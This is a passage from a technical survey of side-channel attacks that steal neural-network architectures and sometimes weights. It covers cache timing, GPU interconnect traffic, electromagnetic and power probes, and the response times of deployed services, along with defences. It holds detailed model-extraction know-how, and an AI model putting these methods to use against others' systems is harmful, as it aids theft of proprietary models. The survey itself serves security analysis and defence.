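A CPU has several cores, which can run different programs at the same time. Each core has its own small caches, and all the cores share a larger one, the last-level cache. Reading from this cache is much faster than fetching data from memory, and any program can measure the difference.

Flush+Reload works when the attacker and the victim use the same copy of some code, such as a software library. The attacker removes a piece of that code from the cache, waits a moment and reads it again. A fast read means the victim ran the code in the meantime, which brought it back into the cache.

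Programs under one operating system normally share libraries, but cloud customers usually get separate virtual machines (VMs), each of which behaves like its own computer. Two VMs share a library only if the cloud provider merges identical memory pages to save space, which is called page de-duplication. In the 2018 version of *Cache Telepathy*, Yan and colleagues wrote that public clouds widely used this feature, but in the 2020 version they wrote that most cloud providers disable it for security.

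Prime+Probe needs no shared code. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and reads it again. If the read is slow, another program has used that part of the cache and pushed the attacker's data out. This signal is noisier, because the attacker can't tell which program was responsible or what it was reading.

### Counting the blocks of a matrix multiplication

*Cache Telepathy* measures the sizes of the matrices in a network that runs on a CPU. Large matrices don't fit in the cache, so software libraries divide them into blocks that fit. The library works through the blocks in nested loops, copying each one into a buffer and then multiplying it. Yan and colleagues count how often the library runs the copying code.

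The attacker needs the block size to turn this count into a matrix size. OpenBLAS is open source, so its block sizes are public. Intel does not publish the block sizes for its MKL library, but Yan and colleagues found them by multiplying larger and larger matrices until the number of blocks went up by one.

Suppose the block size is 320 and a matrix has 4,096 rows, the width of Llama 3.1 8B. The library processes it in 13 blocks, but it would also use 13 for any number of rows from 3,841 to 4,160, so the attacker uses timing to narrow the range. OpenBLAS avoids a small leftover block by dividing the last rows equally between the final two blocks. Here, 11 full blocks leave 576 rows, so the last two blocks have 288 each. Those blocks take about 90% as long as a full one, so the attacker calculates 11 × 320 + 2 × 0.9 × 320 = 4,096. If the attacker measured 88% instead, the result would be 13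 rows too low, and rounding to the nearest multiple of 128 would correct it.

The number of filters in a convolutional layer is easier to measure, because OpenBLAS copies that dimension in much smaller pieces, and counting them gives a nearly exact answer. The other dimensions are harder to measure when they are smaller than two blocks, because the attacker then has no full block to compare with. For one layer of ResNet-50, the attack could only narrow a dimension with a true value of 784 to between 524 and 1,536.

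Yan and colleagues tested the attack on a workstation with a four-core Intel processor. The attacker and the victim ran on separate cores under the same operating system, and the victim used a single thread. These conditions are easier for an attacker than those on a busy cloud server.

### From ranges to 16 candidates

The matrix dimensions give the layer sizes, and the rules of network design narrow many of the ranges. In another ResNet-50 layer, Yan and colleagues measured about 118 filters in the previous layer and found that the filter matrix had between 68 and 384 columns. A filter width of 1 would need 118 × 1² = 118 columns, while a width of 2 would need 118 × 2² = 472, which is too many, so the width is 1. The previous layer actually has 128 filters, but the attack corrects this error by rounding filter counts to multiples of 64.

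Shortcut connections show up as a delay between two multiplications, because the chip has to add two sets of activations. In the later parts of ResNet-50, where the matrices are small, the delay was too short to detect.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers counted the architectures that remained possible:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^46 |
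| OpenBLAS, either technique | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

These figures come from the 2020 version. The 2018 version also ends with 16 candidates for VGG-16 on OpenBLAS, but starts from more than 10^35. The attack is much the same in both versions, but they count candidates differently. Both allow each convolutional layer 32 numbers of filters and 11 widths, or 352 combinations. The 2018 version applies this to all 13 convolutional layers and allows six sizes for each of the three fully connected layers. It gives the total as about 4 × 10^35, although the product is closer to 3 × 10^35. The 2020 version counts only the five distinct convolutional layers, since the others are copies, and 352^5 is 5.4 × 10^12.

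The later figure is the fairer starting point, because the 16 remaining candidates also cover only the distinct layers. Both starting points depend on which sizes the researchers chose to consider, so the number of remaining candidates is more informative. Much of the uncertainty may remain because the attack cannot tell pooling from a larger stride. VGG-16 shrinks the image four times between its five distinct convolutional layers, and two options at each of those four places would give exactly 16 candidates.

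The 2018 version describes Prime+Probe as no less accurate than Flush+Reload. The later results support this for OpenBLAS but not for MKL, which handles small matrices with a single loop that Prime+Probe couldn't follow. Leaving out the last group of layers in ResNet-50 would cut the number of candidates from 5.7 × 10^15 to 41,472.

Yan and colleagues estimate that training every candidate architecture would cost about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and over $884,000 for 6,144, assuming each takes two days on a GPU that costs $3 an hour.

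### Watching the software framework

Most developers build networks with a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which provides a function for each type of layer. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can use Flush+Reload to record when the victim calls these functions. Their attack, DeepRecon, recovers the types, number and order of the layers, but not their sizes. It requires the attacker and the victim to share a copy of the framework.

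DeepRecon counted eight features of a network, such as its convolutional, ReLU and pooling layers, while the network processed one input. The counts were off by an average of 2.3 out of 173 for ResNet-50 and 1.1 out of 62 for VGG-19. Simple classifiers that used only these counts picked the right network from a list of 13 with an average accuracy of 90%, and the best classifier made no mistakes.

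They then worked out the structure of ResNet-50 from the order of the calls. The recorded sequence had gaps and extra layers, but an attacker who knows that ResNets consist of two standard kinds of block could correct these errors.

DeepRecon may also work when a GPU does the calculations, because it does not measure them. The framework still runs on the CPU and calls a function for each layer before the GPU starts work on it, so renting a whole GPU might not protect a company that shares the CPU with an attacker. The attack cannot recover the weights, because the framework runs the same instructions whatever their values.

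*How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time*, a later paper by Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), extended the attack to recover layer sizes. "NAS" stands for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs. As before, the attacker has a VM on the victim's machine and shares the framework library with the victim. The attacker now also records how long each function takes and how many matrix operations it performs. The attacker then compares the victim's times with a table made beforehand by measuring the same functions with many different layer sizes.

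One target was MalConv, which detects malicious software. The recorded functions could fit together in 20 ways, and only the correct one matched the times.

The other victim was ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier produced by an architecture search. It has too many layers for an attacker to try every arrangement, so the researchers first looked for recurring sequences of functions and found nine likely building blocks, which could fit together in 180,224 ways. They then used the sizes to eliminate all but one, which was again correct. For example, one convolutional layer processed each channel separately, and the trace contained 143 matrix operations for it. Since designers usually choose even numbers, the researchers guessed that the layer had 142 or 144 channels, and the actual number was 144.

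The reconstruction took 12 hours on a CPU. Hong and colleagues compare this with 40,000 GPU hours for an architecture search, but that figure is for finding an older network, NASNet. The search for ProxylessNAS itself took 200 GPU hours and started from an existing design.

According to the paper, the attacker did not know which family the network belonged to. For ProxylessNAS, however, the attacker did know the search space, which is the set of parts the search could choose from. It included the types of layer, the possible filter widths and the maximum of nine operations in a block. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can recover a new combination of known parts. A company that had invented a new type of layer would be better protected.

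### Attacks that need no shared library

Flush+Reload fails if the cloud keeps every customer's libraries separate, and so do DeepRecon and the attack on ProxylessNAS, which rely on it. GANRED, which Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava presented in 2020, avoids this problem. According to the University of Maryland's *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award*, it uses Prime+Probe and needs neither shared memory nor an analysis of the victim's library.

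In GANRED, the attacker builds and runs a network, adjusting it until its effect on the cache matches that of the victim's network. The attacker can do this one layer at a time, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of multiplying with each one. GANRED recovered the exact structure of AlexNet and three VGG networks. All four are simple chains of layers, so these tests don't show how well it would handle shortcuts or branches.

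Some developers compile a network into a standalone program, which has no framework functions for an attacker to watch. Liu et al. (2024) used Prime+Probe to infer the architectures of networks compiled this way, so compiling does not by itself keep a network's design secret.

### Sharing a single GPU

Cache attacks are harder on a GPU because programs that share one usually take turns. Each turn is long enough for the victim to use nearly the whole cache. By the attacker's next turn, almost all of the attacker's data is gone from the cache, which reveals very little about the victim.

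Early attacks used the GPU's performance counters, which any user could read at the time. *Rendered Insecure* (2018) used them to spy on both graphics and computing programs, according to *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025). For neural networks, it estimated only the size of one layer in a small network.

*Leaky DNN* (2020) went further by exploiting the GPU's switches between programs. Each switch causes delays that depend on what the previous program was doing. The paper reports that the attack used these delays to recover layer dimensions and other details of the architecture.

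Performance counters can also expose what users write. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attacked mixture-of-experts language models, mainly DeepSeek-V2 Lite. Each expert layer in this model uses 6 of 64 experts per token, and the choice depends on the text. By working out which experts were busy, the attack inferred patients' private inputs with a 99.8% success rate and reconstructed 92.8% of the model's responses. The attacker must share a model library with the victim, and also needs access to the performance counters on a GPU or a shared core on a CPU. Ding and colleagues already knew the model's architecture and did not try to recover it. None of the other experiments in this section reconstructed a language model either.

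### Links between GPUs

Large networks run on several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink. NVLink also lets a program on one GPU read another GPU's memory through that GPU's cache. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) used this for a Prime+Probe attack from one GPU on another, which lets the attacker and the victim run at the same time. The attack identified the victim's application and estimated the size of a hidden layer in a small network.

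Traffic on the links also leaks information. When two programs use a link at once, both slow down. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond the Bridge* that an attacker without special permissions can use this slowdown to identify applications.

*NVBleed* extended the work to 18 applications, of which ten were neural networks in training and eight were simulations of molecules. The attacker repeatedly sent small amounts of data over the victim's link and timed the transfers. In some tests, the attacker also read counters that record how much data crosses each link. On Google Cloud machines, the best classifiers reached the following F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false identifications:

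| GPUs used by the victim | Timing only | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 73.4% | 85.4% |

This attack identifies a network from a short list, and the networks on that list were fairly easy to tell apart. They were trained with data parallelism, in which every GPU has a copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs must keep their copies identical, so the traffic between them grows with the number of weights. The standard VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, while the standard ResNet-18 has about 12 million. Zhang and colleagues left recovering layer sizes to future work.

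In their most surprising result, counters in one VM showed a faint pattern of another VM's traffic, even though the VMs had separate GPUs and the link between them was idle. The victim was using Blender, a graphics program, to draw one of 50 cartoon characters, rather than running a neural network. The attacker identified the character with an F1 score of 88.6%.

Zhang and colleagues rented a single machine with four GPUs and divided it into two VMs themselves. They present the result as a leak between VMs on Google's cloud. The experiment shows that the hardware leaks, but not that Google would place two customers on GPUs connected in this way.

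### Do large developers share hardware with strangers?

Every attack in this section requires the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine, or at least on a GPU linked to the victim's. A company can keep other customers out by renting or owning whole machines. In 2018, Yan and colleagues called a ban on sharing servers an "extreme solution" because it would waste computing power. That objection is strong for small networks, which leave most of a server idle, but weak for the largest models. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A company that runs the model this way needs more than one such server, so it loses little by refusing to share.

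The objection is therefore strong for the largest models, both in training and in use, but weaker for small ones. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights, so several customers could share one GPU. Attackers can also get their programs placed on the same machine as their target. Zhang and colleagues cite researchers who did this on Google Cloud Run, a service for running customers' programs, and then carried out a complete Prime+Probe attack, though not on a neural network.

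The attack can also come from a program that the victim installs or agrees to run, rather than from another customer. Hong and colleagues suggest disguising the attack as a browser extension that the victim installs. Yan and colleagues point out that some machine learning services let customers upload their own code to run on the provider's servers. A developer with a machine to itself may still run software from suppliers or code submitted by its own users. Renting a whole machine therefore protects against strangers only if the developer also controls every program on it.

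The boundary of a whole machine is also becoming less clear. Zhang and colleagues tested systems with eight GPUs, but Nvidia now sells racks in which NVLink connects 72. A customer could rent one server in such a rack and still be connected to other customers' GPUs. Newer systems route NVLink traffic through switches, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, so their results may not apply to these systems.

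### Partitioning and restricted counters

Cloud providers can prevent cache attacks without giving each customer a separate machine. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology reserves part of the last-level cache for each program, so the attacker's data and the victim's no longer push each other out. This leaves the victim with less cache, and Yan and colleagues note that the library would have to use smaller blocks. They expect some loss of speed but consider it reasonable.

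Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a similar feature since the A100. They can split into as many as seven parts, each with its own processors, memory and share of the cache. This protects small models on shared GPUs, provided that the parts share nothing else. It doesn't apply to the links between GPUs. Zhang and colleagues considered a defence that detects contention and separates the programs causing it, but found that NVLink's hardware could not support this.

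Developers can also disguise their networks. Hong and colleagues ran a tiny decoy network beside ResNet-50, so that the attacker recorded the functions of both. The total error in the counts rose from about 3 to between 1,282 and 2,211. But processing an input took between 23.8 and 26.3 seconds instead of 17.9, which is a large slowdown for a commercial service. In their later paper, Hong and colleagues warn that an attacker who watched many runs could find the real network's repeated sequence among the decoy's calls.

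In February 2019, Nvidia released a driver that can limit access to the counters to administrators. This blocks the simplest form of the early GPU attacks, but the restriction is optional. Cloud customers are often administrators of their own VMs, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the major providers let them install older drivers. An attacker could use an older driver to regain access to the counters in their own VM without touching the victim's. A machine's operator can always read the counters, so the restriction would not limit what a governance log could record.

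Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks with fewer or slower measurements. When both programs ran in the same VM, timing alone still identified the Blender character with an F1 score of over 83%. Limiting the counters to one reading a second, the default rate of Nvidia's data-centre telemetry, cut the score to just over 40%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

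## Electromagnetic, magnetic and power measurements

Every chip emits signals as it computes, and an attacker with a sensor nearby can use them to learn the order and length of the steps. The attacker doesn't need to run a program on the chip or tap a data link as the Hermes attack did. Researchers have recovered layers from these signals on microcontrollers, small accelerators and desktop GPUs, but rarely on the kind of chip that runs the largest models.

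### Why a working chip emits signals

A processor calculates by switching transistors on and off. Each switch moves a little charge, so the chip draws more current when more transistors switch. The current creates a magnetic field around the wires carrying it, and changes in the current produce electromagnetic waves. Spies have exploited such emissions since the Second World War, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), and Wim van Eck published the first warning that anyone could do so with equipment on general sale.

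*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao et al., 2021) explains why layers are visible in these signals. A GPU finishes one step of a network, such as a convolution or a ReLU, before it starts the next. It is briefly idle between steps, so the current drops sharply and a recording shows a series of bursts separated by dips. A larger batch makes the bursts stronger until all the GPU's cores are busy, and after that it only makes them longer. The values the GPU processes have no visible effect on this pattern.

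The weights affect a recording only faintly, while the architecture shows up mainly in the much stronger bursts. On many chips, handling a binary number with many 1s takes slightly more power than handling one with few. Noise hides this difference in a single recording, so an attacker has to compare thousands or millions of recordings.

### Complete networks on microcontrollers

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) recovered both in *CSI NN*. They used two microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, which are small processors of the kind found in products such as fitness trackers. They opened the chip packages and held a small electromagnetic probe close to the silicon.

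These chips perform a network's multiplications one at a time, so each neuron appears in the recording as a series of multiplications followed by an activation function. In a network with hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons, the researchers could count all 16 neurons by eye.

The boundaries between layers were harder to see because all the neurons look alike. The researchers found them by testing whether each neuron belongs to the same layer as the one before it, and so multiplies the same inputs, or starts a new layer, and so multiplies the previous layer's outputs. The attacker predicts the signal for each case and chooses the case whose prediction better matches the recording.

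Emissions can reveal which activation function a network uses because the functions take different amounts of time to compute. This is usually not possible from byte counts. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. Tanh and sigmoid have similar averages, but they can be distinguished because the time for tanh varies in much the same way for positive and negative inputs, while the time for sigmoid does not.

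To find a weight, the attacker records the signal while the network processes known inputs, then tests many candidate values for the weight. The attacker multiplies each candidate by the inputs and counts the 1s in the binary results to predict the signal's strength. The candidate whose predictions correlate best with the recordings is probably right. About 1,000 recordings were enough to recover one weight on the 8-bit chip. In one test the attack returned 0.890625 instead of 0.89, an error too small to matter to most networks. Once the attacker has a layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs, which are the known inputs for the next layer.

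Batina and colleagues rebuilt three larger networks on the Cortex-M3 and compared each copy with its original:

| Network | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons, for handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, for small photographs | 78.47% | 78.11% |

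Recovering the convolutional network took up to 50,000 recordings. The attack reconstructed the network in full, without a list of candidates, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The chips were slow and did little in parallel, and signals from the board marked the start and end of each computation. Batina and colleagues argue that an attacker with better antennas would not need to open the chip package, but they did not try this.

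### Layers on a small GPU

A GPU calculates many neurons at once, so an observer can no longer count them one by one. Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021), in *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, tested what an observer can still detect on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer with a 128-core GPU. They removed the heatsink, scanned the chip for the spot with the clearest signal and fixed a probe above it. Their target was a small image classifier with two convolutional layers, which they altered in various ways.

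The layers were still easy to see. Each convolution appeared as a long burst with a smaller one for pooling, and each fully connected layer as a single peak. Extra peaks appeared when the researchers increased the number of fully connected layers from four to five and then six.

The number of neurons affected only how long a layer took. The time rose roughly linearly between 30 and 100 neurons, but even averaging 50 recordings did not reveal a difference of one neuron. An attacker would get an approximate width and have to round it to a likely value.

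Activation functions still differed in running time, but by less than on the microcontroller. For 4,704 inputs, ReLU took 33 to 34 microseconds, tanh 34 to 37, sigmoid 41 to 46 and softmax 123 to 127. The times also depend on the number of inputs, so the attacker must first work out the layer's size. Chmielewski and Weissbart left filter sizes and weights to later work, so the reconstruction is partial.

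### A three-dollar sensor on a power cable

Maia and colleagues recovered much larger networks without touching the chip. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a desktop GPU's power cable. They assume the attacker knows the network's input size, can choose the batch size, and owns a GPU of the same model to practise on.

Like DeepSniffer, the attack uses a neural network that takes the surrounding steps into account. The network labels each sensor reading with the operation that was running. It was trained on 500 networks, some random and some standard, and tested on 64 others with up to 514 steps each. On an Nvidia Titan V, the attack recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of the 64.

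The average error rate was 0.118, in the same range as DeepSniffer's, although Maia and colleagues counted steps rather than layers. Since 40 networks had no errors, the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31. Short steps caused most of the errors. The F1 score was 0.99 for convolutions, but 0.59 for sigmoid functions and 0.50 for average pooling.

In the next stage, separate neural networks estimate each setting of a layer, such as its filter width, from the shape and length of the layer's burst. These estimates were 96% to 97% accurate for convolutional layers, but they are not always consistent with each other. A solver therefore looks for whole numbers that are as close as possible to the estimates while making each layer's output size match the next layer's input size. It uses the same formula for output width as the calculations from memory traffic, and assumes that filter widths are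 odd.

As a final test, the researchers reconstructed seven well-known networks from recordings of four GPU models and trained the copies. No copy's accuracy was more than 1.7 percentage points below the original's. The AlexNet copies scored over 3 points above the original, which suggests that they were not exact. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a reconstruction is correct, as Hua and colleagues also found with AlexNet.

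The sensor takes 47,000 readings a second, or one every 21 microseconds. That is too slow for the activation functions on the Jetson Nano, some of which would get only one or two readings. Maia and colleagues avoid the problem by sending 64 to 96 images at once, which makes each burst stronger and longer. An attacker who could not choose the batch size would need a faster sensor.

The attack also worked when the researchers trained it on one GTX 1080 and used it on another in a different computer. It labelled 94.5% of readings correctly, compared with 96.8% on the Titan V. Training on a different GPU model gave good results only when that model was similar to the victim's.

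### One layer at a time on Google's Edge TPU

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices, with an electromagnetic probe at the chip. In *TPUXtract*, they report recovering all the settings that each layer needs: its type, number of nodes, filter size, number of filters, stride, padding and activation function.

The attackers compare the recording of the first layer with about 5,000 signatures of possible layers, rather than training a classifier on complete networks. The best match determines which 5,000 signatures they try for the second layer, and they repeat this through the last layer. Each step identifies one layer from a list, but together the steps can reconstruct a network that is not on any list. As with GANRED's cache attack, the work for each layer adds to the total instead of multiplying it.

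The attack copies only the model's architecture, not its weights, although SciTechDaily describes the result as a copy of the AI model. SciTechDaily gives the accuracy as 99.91%. NC State, the researchers' university, says they told Google about the weakness.

### Language models and other transformers

A transformer's repeated blocks are easy to see in its emissions. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and held a probe against the underside of the board. The recording for a single token shows the model's 16 blocks one after another, followed by the large multiplication that scores the vocabulary. The researchers already knew the architecture and wanted to learn what the model was writing. Their attack was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 sensitive words the model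 had produced.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, ran the same model on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, and recorded it with an antenna 25 centimetres away, then a metre away behind glass. Close to a source, its electric and magnetic fields are complicated and fade quickly. Further out, in the far field, they travel as ordinary radio waves. A standard formula puts the boundary at 2D²/λ, where D is the width of the source and λ is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 centimetres wide and a wavelength of 12 centimetres, that is about 1 centimetre, although other parts of the card may also have been radiating, which would put the boundary further out.

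Each token was clearly visible as one pass through the model, and larger batches made the passes longer. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture, so they did not try to count blocks or measure matrices. But they found much stronger radiation at the GPU memory's clock frequency than at the processor's, in line with earlier work on recovering architectures from a distance. They chose the weaker processor signal because they were looking for weights. The memory's emissions may be more useful for recovering the layers.

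When a language model generates one sequence at a time, the duration of each burst of memory reads could in principle replace the byte counts used to calculate layer sizes. At 2 terabytes per second, reading a feed-forward matrix of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 59 microseconds and reading a query matrix about 17. The ratio of these times is 3.5, which matches the ratio of the model's feed-forward width (14,336) to its hidden width (4,096). An observer who also knew the memory's speed could estimate the actual sizes. Maia's sensor would take only one to three readings during each of these bursts, and no published experiment appears to have tried this method with a faster sensor.

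*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses the GPU's own power and temperature readings, so it needs no external sensor. Any user can normally get these readings through Nvidia's standard tool. Most of the tests ran on an A40, a data-centre GPU. Each recording covered two minutes of continuous work, with about seven readings a second, and there were 100 recordings of each model.

The task was identification, although the researchers present the results as extracting architectural details. For nine transformers they had built themselves, a classifier chose the number of attention heads from four possible values without error. A second classifier then picked the number of blocks, with accuracies between 96.25% and 100%. For eight public language models, the classifier named the model's family correctly 89% of the time on average. It was always right about the number of blocks in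 Meta's models, but there were only two, with 12 and 24 blocks. The researchers did not test any model whose number of blocks was absent from the training data.

The recordings also did not reveal how wide the layers were. To show what an attacker could do, Chaudhuri and colleagues built a substitute for one translation model, using the correct number of blocks and heads and guessing the rest. The substitute's translations scored about 93 for similarity to the original's, whether the feed-forward dimension was 512, 1,024 or 2,048. A good substitute is therefore weak evidence that the attacker has found the true dimensions.

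Running other work on the GPU had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. It still identified the family about 89% of the time with a large matrix multiplication in the background, and slightly less often with three or four programs running. This matters for cloud customers who share a partitioned GPU, because the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip. The tests only imitate such sharing, however, because the A40 does not support Nvidia's hardware partitioning. Nvidia told the researchers that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing and partitioned GPUs. The once-per-second logs proposed for detecting training also contain power and temperature readings.

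### Why weights are harder to extract than architecture

Kraken also measures how readily weights leak from a modern GPU. With a probe directly above the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, the attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. A typical weight required 100,000 to 300,000 recordings. BarraCUDA, an earlier attack on a Jetson by several of the same researchers, needed millions. The improvement came from modelling groups of 32 threads that use the same weight at the same moment, instead of treating all but one thread in each group as noise.

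The attacker also had to choose inputs that were mostly zero, so that each result depended on a single weight. This doesn't work on a language model, which turns each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't set. In the far-field test, the researchers supplied the first seven weights of a group, so the attack had to recover only the eighth. After 2 million recordings from a metre away, the correct value ranked first out of about 5,100 for one matrix, but not for the other two. Horvath and colleagues call this a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

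In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who measures the signal without noise, to test whether better equipment would solve the problem. Such an attacker can recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method, from fewer than ten recordings, but 150,000 recordings were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier exactly.

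Rounding is one reason weights are hard to tell apart. Networks usually calculate with low-precision numbers, and a layer adds up hundreds of products. In the 16-bit format studied, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If the running total is around 10, two weights whose products differ by 0.001 will often give exactly the same total, so the chip behaves the same way for both. Deeper layers also discard detail from the input, so their activations vary less and give the attacker fewer ways to distinguish weights.

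The attack therefore needs many more recordings for each extra layer. In VGG-11, 500 recordings were enough to recover the second layer approximately, but the third layer needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Batina and colleagues expected the effort to grow in proportion to the size of the network, but their networks had at most five layers with weights, too few to show the problem clearly.

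An attacker may be able to match a network's accuracy without recovering its exact weights. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 recordings were enough to produce a copy of the eight-layer network that was as accurate as the original, and 20,000 were enough for VGG-11. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, 200,000 recordings were not enough, and the computing alone cost over $5,000.

The attack failed almost immediately when Qaiss and colleagues added realistic noise, which they set to match BarraCUDA's results. Those results came from a network with random weights and an attacker who always knew the earlier weights. On a trained network, an attacker without that knowledge recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights from about 12 million recordings, and under 2% of the second layer's.

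Recovering an architecture avoids most of these difficulties. It requires finding only a few settings per layer instead of millions of weights, the signal is strong enough to see in one or a few recordings, and a wrong setting for one layer is often inconsistent with the layers around it.

Qaiss and colleagues go further and assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, because it is often public or easy to infer. It is not public when a company keeps its design secret. To support the claim that it is easy to infer, they cite four works, which used small edge GPUs, desktop cards and, in DeepSniffer's case, Nvidia's own profiler. These works support the assumption for a chip that the attacker can hold, but they are much weaker evidence for a chip in someone else's server.

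### What carries over to data centres

Only one of these experiments used a current type of data-centre GPU, and it was one that identified known models:

| Experiment | Chip | Sensor | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Two microcontrollers | Probe at the opened chip | Small networks, including weights |
| Chmielewski and Weissbart | Jetson Nano | Probe above the chip, heatsink removed | Layers, activation functions and approximate widths |
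| Maia and colleagues | Desktop GPUs | A few millimetres from the power cable | Layers and sizes |
| Kurian and colleagues | Edge TPU | Probe at the chip | Layers and sizes |
| Horvath and colleagues | RTX 4090 | Antenna at 25 and 100 centimetres | Number of tokens, traces of weights |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A40 | Built into the GPU | Which known model was running |

Physical access is the most obvious obstacle. Alhalawani and colleagues point out that small devices often stand in public places, while servers are in strictly controlled buildings. Placing a probe at the chip is also impractical on a powerful GPU, because it requires removing the heatsink and the GPU would soon overheat. An antenna avoids that problem, but in the Kraken tests only air or glass separated the antenna from the GPU. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop the leak, and a server has a metal case.

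Maia's method needs a power cable that serves a single GPU. Some data-centre GPUs are cards with their own cable, but the versions in the largest systems draw power through a board they share with other GPUs. An attacker could instead put a sensor on the server's main supply, but it would measure the combined current of all the GPUs, processors and fans. The power supply also smooths out fast changes, so short steps would probably disappear from the measurement.

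The combined current of many GPUs might still reveal a model's repeating blocks if each GPU holds a piece of every matrix. In that arrangement, the GPUs all work on the same layer at the same time, so their current should rise and fall together. If the GPUs hold different blocks or work for different customers, their patterns would overlap and blur. None of these experiments tested either arrangement.

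Software also affects how much these measurements reveal. The attacks on GPUs rely on dips in the signal between steps, and merging several operations into one kernel removes some of those dips. Batina and colleagues suggest two deliberate defenses, both of which slow the computation. Running a layer's multiplications in random order makes weights harder to recover but leaves the layers visible. Making activation functions take the same time for every input could hide which function a layer uses.

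The owner of the data centre is best placed to carry out such an attack, because they can install sensors anywhere in the building. Confidential computing is meant to keep a customer's model secret from that owner, but neither its encryption nor turning off the built-in readings stops the owner from measuring the current in a power cable.

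## Timing measurements of deployed services

Customers of an AI service can't observe its chips, but they can time its answers, and some services also give the probability of each token the model writes. A governance log leaks something new only if it reveals more than customers can already learn this way. Researchers have used the probabilities to find the exact width of several commercial language models. Timing has given much rougher results.

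### Estimating depth from a total running time

In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) tried to copy an image classifier using only its answers and the total time it took to process an image. Layers run in order, so a deeper network usually takes longer. The attacker rents the same type of processor that the service uses, times 100 networks of known depth on it, and fits a statistical model that predicts depth from running time.

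The researchers tested this on three networks similar to VGG, with 9, 11 and 13 layers, counting pooling layers. Their best model predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8 layers. They rounded each up to the next whole number, which made all three correct, but ordinary rounding would have given 10 layers for the second network. Across their collection of timed networks, the typical error was about two layers.

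Once the attacker has the victim network's depth, a search program generates networks with that many layers and trains them to imitate the victim's outputs. After 50 attempts per victim, the best copies were 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The search could not have found the true architectures, because it used extra convolutional layers in place of the pooling layers that all three victims had.

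Duddu and colleagues ran the neural networks on their own server rather than attacking a remote service. They used a clock that counts only the program's own processor time, which excludes delays from the network and from other programs.

### Why one total time fits many designs

Duddu and colleagues also timed three versions each of VGG-16 and VGG-19, with different numbers of weights:

| Network | Weights | Time |
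|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 133 million | 0.50 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 0.60 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 156 million | 0.86 seconds |
| VGG-19 | 137 million | 0.55 seconds |
| VGG-19 | 144 million | 0.76 seconds |
| VGG-19 | 168 million | 1.11 seconds |

The smallest VGG-19 is faster than two of the three VGG-16s, even though it has three more layers. Total time depends on both the number of layers and the average time per layer, so networks with different numbers of layers can have the same total time. Per-kernel timing avoids this problem because it measures each piece of work separately.

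A total time can still help identify a network from a list of known ones. The attack in *Stealing the Invisible* (2024) uses it to rule out most of the image classifiers on its list, then sends altered images that the remaining candidates classify differently.

Timing is similarly ambiguous for language models. The three designs compared earlier, which have 8, 32 and 128 blocks but equal numbers of weights, would generate text for a single user at about the same speed.

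But a customer can get more information by changing the length of the prompt. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. *Mirage* (2026) defines the time to first token as the delay before the answer begins, which is mostly queueing and prompt processing. Two kinds of work take up the processing time:

- Multiplying by the weights takes time proportional to prompt length × blocks × width².
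- Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so it takes time proportional to prompt length² × blocks × width.

Dividing the time for the weights by the time for attention cancels out the number of blocks, so in principle the ratio gives the width. All three designs would take the same time for the weights, but the time for attention would double from 8 to 32 blocks and again from 32 to 128.

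### Exact widths from output scores

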